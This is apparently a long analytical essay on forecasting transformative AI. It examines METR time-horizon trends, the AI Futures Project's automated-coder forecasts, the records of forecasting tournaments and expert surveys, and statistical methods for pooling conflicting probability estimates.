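| 4 months | 3 working years | late 2029 | summer 2028 |
| 5.5 months | 1 working year | summer 2030 | early 2029 |
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | spring 2031 | mid-2029 |

The later date moves more because there are more doublings before it to shorten. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on), so the curve would reach every horizon by August 2029. A forecaster who accepts this curve would therefore get similar dates whether the requirement is one year or three.

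### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo has used both sets of inputs in this example. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027* and published a more elaborate model, the AI Futures Model, around the start of 2026. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company developing AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An automated coder might still be bad at choosing research directions, so it could arrive well before AGI. The model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder requires, using the time horizon as a guide, and then forecasts when that much will be available.

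In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought its forecasts for the milestone forward. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks and added three new AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. As evidence from outside the forecasting model, the update cited the popularity of coding agents such as Claude Code, whose annualised revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

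If the doubling time stays constant, Kokotajlo's old inputs give spring 2031 and his new ones give mid-2029, both at least a year later than his published medians. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the dates move to mid-2029 and spring 2028, much closer to his medians. The 10 percent is arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that a forecast like his depends heavily on expecting progress to accelerate.

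The April reasons are also not fully independent, because the new tasks, the new models and the shorter doubling time all come from one series of measurements. The lower requirement is a judgement about a single model, and no experiment had shown that a one-year horizon would be enough.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that "it's even unclear whether any finite value would". They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate, which can produce vastly different dates. So they added two other methods.

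Their favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

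As hoped, the arrival level matters much less here. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The date is more sensitive to the present level, and estimates of that differ widely. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave answers averaging 4. Starting from 4 rather than 1.2 puts the date in autumn 2027 instead of spring 2029.

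The doubling time also relies heavily on what employees report. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. He argues that employees' exaggeration would distort the trend only if the exaggeration were growing. It might well be, given how fast enthusiasm for coding agents has risen.

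The other new method extrapolates revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had passed an annual rate of $10 billion by April. Three more years of that growth would bring it to $10 trillion, and a fourth to nearly the size of today's world economy. The trend therefore has to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy, and whether it will is what forecasters are trying to predict.

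All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak support for those dates, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and could see what dates the other methods implied. It is still some evidence, since the methods could have given very different dates.

| August 2026 forecast for an automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
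|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. All three forecasters moved to earlier dates in November, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Although they work together on one model, the last column of the table shows that they differ by forty years on the date by which they would be 90 percent sure.

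### How much should the time-horizon graph count?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph should count for nothing. His main complaint is about METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. METR recruited largely through its employees' contacts and got only about three successful attempts per task. It paid by the hour, which rewards slowness, and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Most of the people it timed had little experience of the particular problem. On a set of issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people it had hired. A "five-hour" task may therefore take an expert an hour or less.

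He also objects that 11 of the 35 groups of tasks he could check from METR's main collection had published solutions, which the models may have memorised, and that the tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. No model in METR's original study succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half of the tasks.

METR has responded to doubts about the human times by saying that even a tenfold error would not change the broad conclusion. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so if the true horizon in April 2026 was 18 minutes instead of three hours, the date in the worked example moves from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

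Witkin answers that the errors needn't be the same for short and long tasks. Suppose METR has the right times for tasks of a few minutes, but specialists could do its five-hour tasks in half an hour. The horizon doubled about every four months between late 2023, when GPT-4's was 3.6 minutes, and two years later, when Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes. If the 320 minutes should be 32, the horizon doubled about every eight months, and that pace alone would move the mid-2029 date to 2032.

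ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts made the AIs' horizons 28 to 47 percent longer, so METR's method doesn't err only in the AIs' favour. METR may also have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short and hide some of the growth, but this hasn't been tested. Witkin's scenario would exaggerate the growth instead. Timing specialists on the long tasks would settle the question.

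I would not go as far as Witkin and give the graph no weight. His readers didn't either, and one replied that it "clearly" contains some signal. If horizons had stayed at a few minutes since 2023, sceptics would rightly have cited that as evidence for a lower probability of transformative AI, so the rise in horizons has to raise that probability. There are better reasons than Witkin's for keeping the increase small.

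Tasks don't get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tasks. The tasks can't explain all of it, because Claude's horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 between February and November 2025, beyond the easy stretch, with a doubling time of under four months.

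The more serious reason is that METR's tasks have answers a program can check, so companies can train AI on such tasks by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

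*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at work inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's trend for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect, because he infers the METR horizons from an index of other benchmarks, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if his figures are right, a constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only five doublings, or 20 months. The difference in growth rates matters more. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated horizons. If that continues, METR's doubling time is the wrong one for forecasting real work. Four months of data from one company can't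 establish this, but more measurements of this kind could.

### Where the disagreement comes from

With steady doubling, forecasters can disagree widely about the task horizon that transformative AI requires and still get similar dates. If the horizon doubles every four months, a requirement of one working month gives early 2028, and a requirement of ten working years gives mid-2030. Forecasters' main disagreement is whether any horizon on tasks like METR's would be enough. Someone who thinks transformative AI also needs judgement or the ability to work with other people, and that learning to do longer coding tasks won't bring these, can accept every point on the graph and get no date from it.

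It is hard to tell whether the trend is exponential or faster. When METR compared curves in March 2025, a steady exponential fitted much better than a faster-than-exponential one. Later doubling times were shorter. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This could be a continuing acceleration, or a single change of pace when companies began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. In the second case growth might slow, because reinforcement learning can't take up more than the entire training budget, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* sketches a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, shows no such slowdown. But it is no faster than the 89 days METR had already measured for models since 2024, so for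 now a single change of pace seems the better reading, though the tasks have changed. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that the shape means much, since no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. A curve that bends upwards when capability is measured in hours might be straight, or bend downwards, on another reasonable scale.

Future compute matters just as much, though people who argue about the graph often leave it out. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year while the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes about 2.2 times more effective compute. If companies had stopped adding computing power in April 2026 and only the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms had continued, each doubling would take nearly nine months, and the mid-2029 date would become early 2033. Even that may be too early, because researchers need computing power to find better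 algorithms. AI that took over part of their work would bring the date forward.

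## Whose forecasts of AI have been accurate?

Forecasters now have a record on questions that took between a few months and about three years to settle. Most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while the heads of AI companies tended to predict advances too early. Nobody has a record yet on fifteen-year forecasts of transformative AI, so the existing record helps only if skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting.

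### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent measured record of forecasting world events over short periods, and the other 89 were experts, about 30 of them in AI. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for explaining their reasons well.

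Because nobody could score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, the institute rewarded participants on the distant questions for guessing what the others would say. Superforecasters did better at this, but only because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought. Long debate brought the superforecasters and AI experts hardly any closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that both groups gave powerful AI about a 90 percent chance by 2100, but the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by then at 3 percent and the superforecasters at 0.38 percent.

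The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 out of 172 questions whose answers are known. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on each of four questions about AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
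| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts forecast AI progress badly, though better than the superforecasters did. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, and the experts did worse on green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts expected more of the technology in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. General optimism about technology would have produced much the same scores as an understanding of AI.

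Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited such rules because they concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

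### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the project aims to find out what each group believes about AI and why. Because many of the same people keep answering, the institute can also see when they change their minds.

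Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey. The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a date of 2047.

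The experts' date of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that included, their curve crosses 50 percent in the late 2050s and stands at roughly 22 percent in 2040. (This is a rough calculation, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

The same survey also asked panelists to spread their probability over a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, and the superforecasters gave it 31.5 percent. Reaching those levels is close to the definition of transformative AI, and the probabilities are not so far from "a 50 percent chance within fifteen years". So the panel seems to think AI is much more likely to matter as much as agriculture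 by 2040 than to meet the panel's definition of AGI by then. Some panelists may believe that AI can transform the world without matching professionals at everything. The gap may also come partly from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers raise an average but not a median.

Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' expected level had risen by 0.20 since the summer of 2025 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters now expect AI to reach an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. People who still cite superforecasters as sceptics are relying on views from 2022.

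The panel's short-range forecasts were still too slow. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected growth had appeared in under three weeks.

LEAP also shows how easily survey answers can be misread, even by the people who wrote the question. An early survey asked what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. These are different, because someone who is sure that progress won't be rapid may still expect a fifth of the panel to say it was. Readers objected in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute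 corrected its report.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The big surveys reach many more specialists, but each person spends little time on the answers and gains nothing by being right. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares two of them. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2058, and a new group in 2019 gave the same chance by 2060. But the 2019 survey also asked some of the 2016 participants again, and their date had moved from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models began to improve quickly.

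The forecast date was still 2060 in 2022 but fell to 2047 a year later, and Sarma and colleagues treat this 13-year drop as one of the main changes in expert opinion. The drop is probably real, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the questions hardly changed between surveys. But wording has a much larger effect, as the answers to the tasks and occupations questions were 69 years apart. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to notice the contradiction, and the earlier surveys showed the same pattern.

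Survey results also depend on analysts' judgement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that analysts must decide how to fit a curve to each response and how to combine thousands of curves. Researchers who are hopeful about their field may also be more willing to reply, a bias that Grace and colleagues tried to measure and limit.

The 2016 survey of 352 researchers, which covered 32 specific milestones, was accurate at first. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the researchers' dates with events and judged them "just right" overall, but that review came early in the recent run of fast progress. A December 2024 survey has already proved too conservative. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September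 2026.

### People who expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked the public to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and they were unusually optimistic in this report's sense. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

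| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
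| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, though those who answered late had an advantage. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. Even this optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he scored his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he had forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32 percent at the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast a lower score. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also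 forecast a score of 23 percent at the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI reached 53 percent a year before then.

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high. His prediction of a six-hour time horizon at 80 percent success looked about right in October.

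Todd says his forecasts were too slow partly because he assumed that the faster progress seen since 2024 would fade. He had also been treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent more like a rise from 10 to 12, although it is the same step as a rise from 10 to 20 if scores improve by a constant factor. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and his conclusion suits someone who already expected AGI soon. But he and the other panelists recorded their LEAP forecasts in advance, so hindsight can't have changed the numbers.

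The *AI 2027* scenario has so far erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the real rate of change in each quantity the scenario predicts with the scenario's rate. In February 2026 they put the overall pace of progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's. In August Lifland and colleagues revised this to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, the 16 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to August 2026 would have brought as much progress as 12 months in the scenario.

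The grade depends a lot on the method of averaging. In February, averaging over kinds of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent. The August grading also dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute, so the improvement may partly reflect a different set of questions. Some things went faster than in the scenario, which has the top AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the Chinese government had not, as far as the graders could tell, merged the country's AI projects, and the public had not become nearly as concerned about AI as predicted.

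Kokotajlo uses the pace to forecast. If events continue at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it arrives in early 2028. This assumes the later part of the scenario will run as close to schedule as the earlier part. The graders have so far tested only the earlier part. The most disputed part, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within about a year, is still ahead.

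### Forecasts that were too fast

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The only correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

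Five high-profile predictions can't establish how often company leaders are right, and a simple count of misses treats a delay of months like a delay of decades. Todd thinks the leaders' forecasts were only a little too early, and suggests that what they promised in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. If the same ratio held for AGI, a promise of three years would mean three to nine, well within fifteen. But nobody has shown that errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, and a coding tool arriving a year late is a poor guide to how late a scientific breakthrough will be.

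Forecasts of little change in the wider economy have been right so far. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. Neither GDP nor employment has shown a large effect of AI. People with very different timelines made this forecast, so its accuracy hardly helps to choose between those timelines. It does count against anyone who predicted a sudden shock to jobs, including some of the AI Digest forecasters, who overestimated public alarm as a result.

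Almost everyone has been overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, describes a quiz in which he asked readers for ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the answer. When asked how the best AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027, people gave ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows a group of well-known forecasters who moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Only Todd moved his earlier in 2025, which now looks like the better reading of that year.

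### What is a good short record worth?

The tournament's four AI questions are weaker evidence for the experts over the superforecasters than they first appear. The probability the experts gave to the actual outcome was 2.3 times the superforecasters' on MATH, 3.5 times on MMLU, 2.2 times on QuALITY and 3.7 times on the olympiad. Multiplying these gives a likelihood ratio of about 65, but that is legitimate only if the four results are independent, and they plainly aren't. Language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who failed to foresee that was likely to get all four wrong. Counted as one surprise, the results give a ratio of between 2 and 4. Todd's examples from 2025 and 2026 aren't independent either, because mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all depend on how good the leading models are.

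How accurate forecasters appear also depends on which questions are chosen. Benchmarks are popular with forecasters because they produce a clear number on a known date. AI Digest designed its survey to track a view of the future like that of *AI 2027*, and about half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research. Sceptics more often make claims about how reliable AI will be in ordinary work, which are harder to score. A prediction can also come true without resolving the disagreement behind it. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one from the journalist Kevin Roose that some company would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's president made that claim in September 2026, but people still disagree about whether AGI exists.

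Even a fair contest over benchmarks might not identify the better long-range forecaster. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with views about the risks up to 2100. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold much the same range of long-term views, listening only to the accurate ones won't change the forecast. The tournament result concerns risk rather than timelines, though, and 38 questions on mixed subjects are a weak test of anyone's skill. Skill at predicting benchmarks might not carry over because forecasters can disagree about what the scores mean for AGI. Epoch AI suggests that this is the main disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI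 to take decades.

An example shows how much the record should change someone's probability of transformative AI. Suppose an onlooker gives 20 percent to the view that AI will improve quickly and transform the world within fifteen years, 30 percent to the view that it will improve quickly on tests without transforming the world that soon, and 50 percent to slow progress on both. Suppose also that the results of the last few years had a 60 percent chance of occurring if either fast view is true, and 15 percent if the slow view is true. Her probability of transformation within fifteen years then rises from 20 to 32 percent. Further record scores on benchmarks will raise it more, but never above 40 percent, because they are evidence against only the slow view. To go higher, she needs evidence that separates the two fast views, such as what AI does for the people and companies that use it.

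Forecasters can still use the record to correct their own habits. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance should probably forecast faster progress next time, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025, with better results afterwards. The next set of tournament questions will settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the AI experts 9 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

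## How can conflicting evidence be turned into one probability?

Someone who has consulted history, trends and other people's forecasts will usually have several probabilities that disagree. Counting the years since 1956 gives AGI a chance of a few percent by 2041, while a forecaster who extrapolates time horizons may think transformative AI very likely by then. Combining such numbers takes judgement, but a forecaster can split the judgement into steps that other people can check:

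1. Fix the event, the year and any condition, such as "no deliberate slowdown".
2. Choose a prior from history, ignoring today's AI.
3. List the methods and forecasts to combine, noting which of them share data or people.
4. Give each one a weight before working out what answer the weights produce.
5. Combine them with a rule that suits where they came from.
6. Compare the result with the prior, and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to explain the difference.
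7. Write down which future results would move the number, and how far.

Epoch AI took several of these steps in a 2023 review of AI timelines. Eight of its staff weighted five models and, separately, five judgement-based forecasts. The combined models gave a 27 percent chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050, and the combined judgements gave 57 percent. Epoch AI kept the two groups apart because it saw the models as roughly a source of priors, and the judgements as what people believed after also considering other evidence. That is a good reason not to average the two figures. The review was weakest on the first step, as Epoch AI acknowledged, because the forecasts concerned different events. One model, for example, predicted when someone could simulate a whole human brain on a computer.

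### Which average?

Suppose three forecasts give transformative AI a 3, 70 and 90 percent chance by 2041. Their average is 54 percent. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 0.031, 2.33 and 9. Their product is 0.65, and the cube root of that is 0.87, which is equivalent to a probability of 46 percent. So the choice of rule determines whether the result is above or below 50 percent.

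| Rule | Forecasts of 3, 70 and 90% | Forecasts of 0.3, 70 and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 54% | 53% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 46% | 28% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |

The last column shows that lowering one forecast from 3 to 0.3 percent hardly changes the average but cuts the geometric result by more than a third.

Averaging the probabilities is right for a forecaster who believes that one of three methods is sound but has no idea which. She gives each a one-third chance of being the sound one, and the average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this rule and points out a flaw in the geometric rule, which can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the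 others, the geometric rule gives every outcome 32.5 percent, for a total of only 97.5. The same thing can happen with a timeline divided into "before 2032", "2032 to 2041" and "later or never". A forecaster can avoid it by pooling the chance of arrival by each year and calculating the probability of each period from the resulting curve.

The geometric rule suits the overall judgements of several people who have each considered everything they know. If one of them says 0.3 percent instead of 3, they are claiming about ten times as much evidence against arrival, but an average of the probabilities barely reflects that difference. Commenters on the same essay report that the geometric rule has been more accurate on Metaculus questions. This supports the rule, though settled questions can't show which rule works best for fifteen-year forecasts of AI.

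A single careless answer can badly distort the result of either rule. If nine people correctly put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the average is one in a hundred. With the geometric rule, a single answer of zero makes the pooled answer zero. The median is safer for a large survey in which some people answer without thinking, but it doesn't reflect how far apart the forecasts are.

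In the example, the choice depends on where the 3 percent came from. If it is a base rate, it leaves out everything known about today's AI and may not be the right method, so the average of 54 percent is easier to defend. If it is the considered view of an economist who has studied the recent evidence, 46 percent is the better answer.

The weights given to different models can matter more than the rule used to pool them. Epoch AI's staff gave the biological-anchors model anything from 14 to 83 percent of the weight. Combining the models' published figures gives a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 with the weights of the person who trusted that model least, and 41 percent with those of the person who trusted it most. Changing the pooling rule while keeping the staff's average weights moves the result by only about 5 percentage points. Epoch AI says its results are even more sensitive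 to the pooling rule than to the weights, but judging by its own figures, the opposite seems true for 2050.

The weights should also change as evidence arrives. Suppose a new result is twice as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2041 as if it isn't, whichever of the three methods is sound. Updating the estimates of 3, 70 and 90 percent separately and averaging them with equal weights again gives 61 percent. The correct answer is 70 percent, because the methods that gave the result a higher probability should gain weight. Davidson reweights his rules this way, although he set the initial weights by intuition.

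### Forecasts that share their evidence

Averaging forecasts can give the wrong answer, because the right probability may lie outside their range. Suppose two people both start at 17 percent and move to 30 after seeing independent evidence. Each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Somebody who learns of both pieces of evidence should multiply the ratios and move from 17 to 47 percent, well above either forecast. If the two had read the same METR graph, the second forecast would add nothing to the first, and the answer would be 30.

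Many AI forecasts draw on the same sources. A reader commenting on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a forum version of Epoch AI's review, wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, and assumed that the Metaculus figure drew on the others. Other forecasts in the review overlap too. Among the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch AI's staff gave the most weight to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen partly for doing well on Metaculus, and the next most to Metaculus itself. Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast came third. It was based on an updated version of her biological-anchors model, which already had half the weight among the model-based forecasts. The review's ten forecasts therefore represent far fewer independent opinions. A simple precaution is to combine related forecasts first and give the group a single weight.

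### How much evidence does 50 percent require?

The sixth step checks the pooled number another way. The forecaster divides her final odds by her starting odds to get the likelihood ratio that all her evidence together must have.

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | none | 5 | 44 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |

Counting the years since 1956 without transformative AI gives a prior of at most about 17 percent. Three independent results, each twice as probable if transformative AI is coming as if it is not, would raise that above 50 percent. It would take five such results starting from 5 percent, and seven starting from 1 percent.

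This check can expose a mistake in the pooling. Suppose the 3 percent in the earlier example is also the forecaster's prior. By accepting the geometric result of 46 percent, she implies that what she knows about today's AI is 28 times as probable if transformative AI is coming by 2041 as it is if it isn't. If she can defend a ratio of only 10 from the evidence, her probability should be 24 percent. Either her prior is too low, or she has underrated the evidence, or the forecasts of 70 and 90 percent are too high. She should find out which before publishing a number.

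People often inflate the ratio by counting the same evidence several times. For example, AI might set a record in programming, then one in mathematics, and AI companies might then earn more than expected. Each result, taken alone, might have an 80 percent chance if transformative AI is coming by 2041 and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. Multiplying the three ratios of 2 gives 8, which raises a prior of 17 percent to 62 percent.

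But all three depend on how good the leading models are, as Todd's examples did, so the forecaster should ask how probable each result was *given the ones before it*. With plausible (but invented) figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Result | If transformative AI is coming by 2041 | If it isn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in programming | 80% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Record in mathematics, given the first | 95% | 85% | 1.12 |
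| Higher revenue, given both records | 97% | 92% | 1.05 |

The combined ratio is about 2.4, which raises the prior only from 17 percent to 33 percent. Nobody knows these conditional probabilities precisely, but rough guesses are better than treating the results as independent. Sceptics can also mistake related evidence for independent evidence. Few lost jobs, little growth in productivity and low spending on AI by ordinary firms may all result from slow adoption, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

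### Updates have to balance

If a forecaster would raise her probability on seeing a certain result, she must lower it if that result doesn't occur. This is because, before she knows the result, the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must equal her present one. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong article, explains that this applies to the size of the changes as well as their direction, so a small chance of strong evidence one way must be balanced by a large chance of weak evidence the other way.

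Take a forecaster at 30 percent who thinks an indicator has a 40 percent chance of appearing by the end of next year, and says it would raise her to 55 percent. If *x* is her probability should it fail to appear, then

0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × *x* = 30,

which makes *x* about 13 percent. Many people would happily announce the rise to 55 and forget about the fall to 13. But if she planned to stay at 30 when the indicator didn't appear, her average later probability would be 40 percent, and she ought to be at 40 already. The indicator also needs a deadline, since otherwise she can always say that it hasn't appeared *yet*.

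The fall is much smaller when the indicator was unlikely. If she gave a breakthrough only a 5 percent chance, and it would have raised her probability to 80 percent, its absence lowers her probability from 30 percent to about 27. Sceptics therefore can't reasonably ask an optimist to give up because an unlikely breakthrough didn't happen.

Balance also limits how far a sceptic can expect to be persuaded. If he puts the probability at 5 percent but sees an even chance that next year's AI systems will move him to 20 percent, his estimate should be at least 10 percent today. If he waits to see those systems before raising it, he is ignoring what he already expects.

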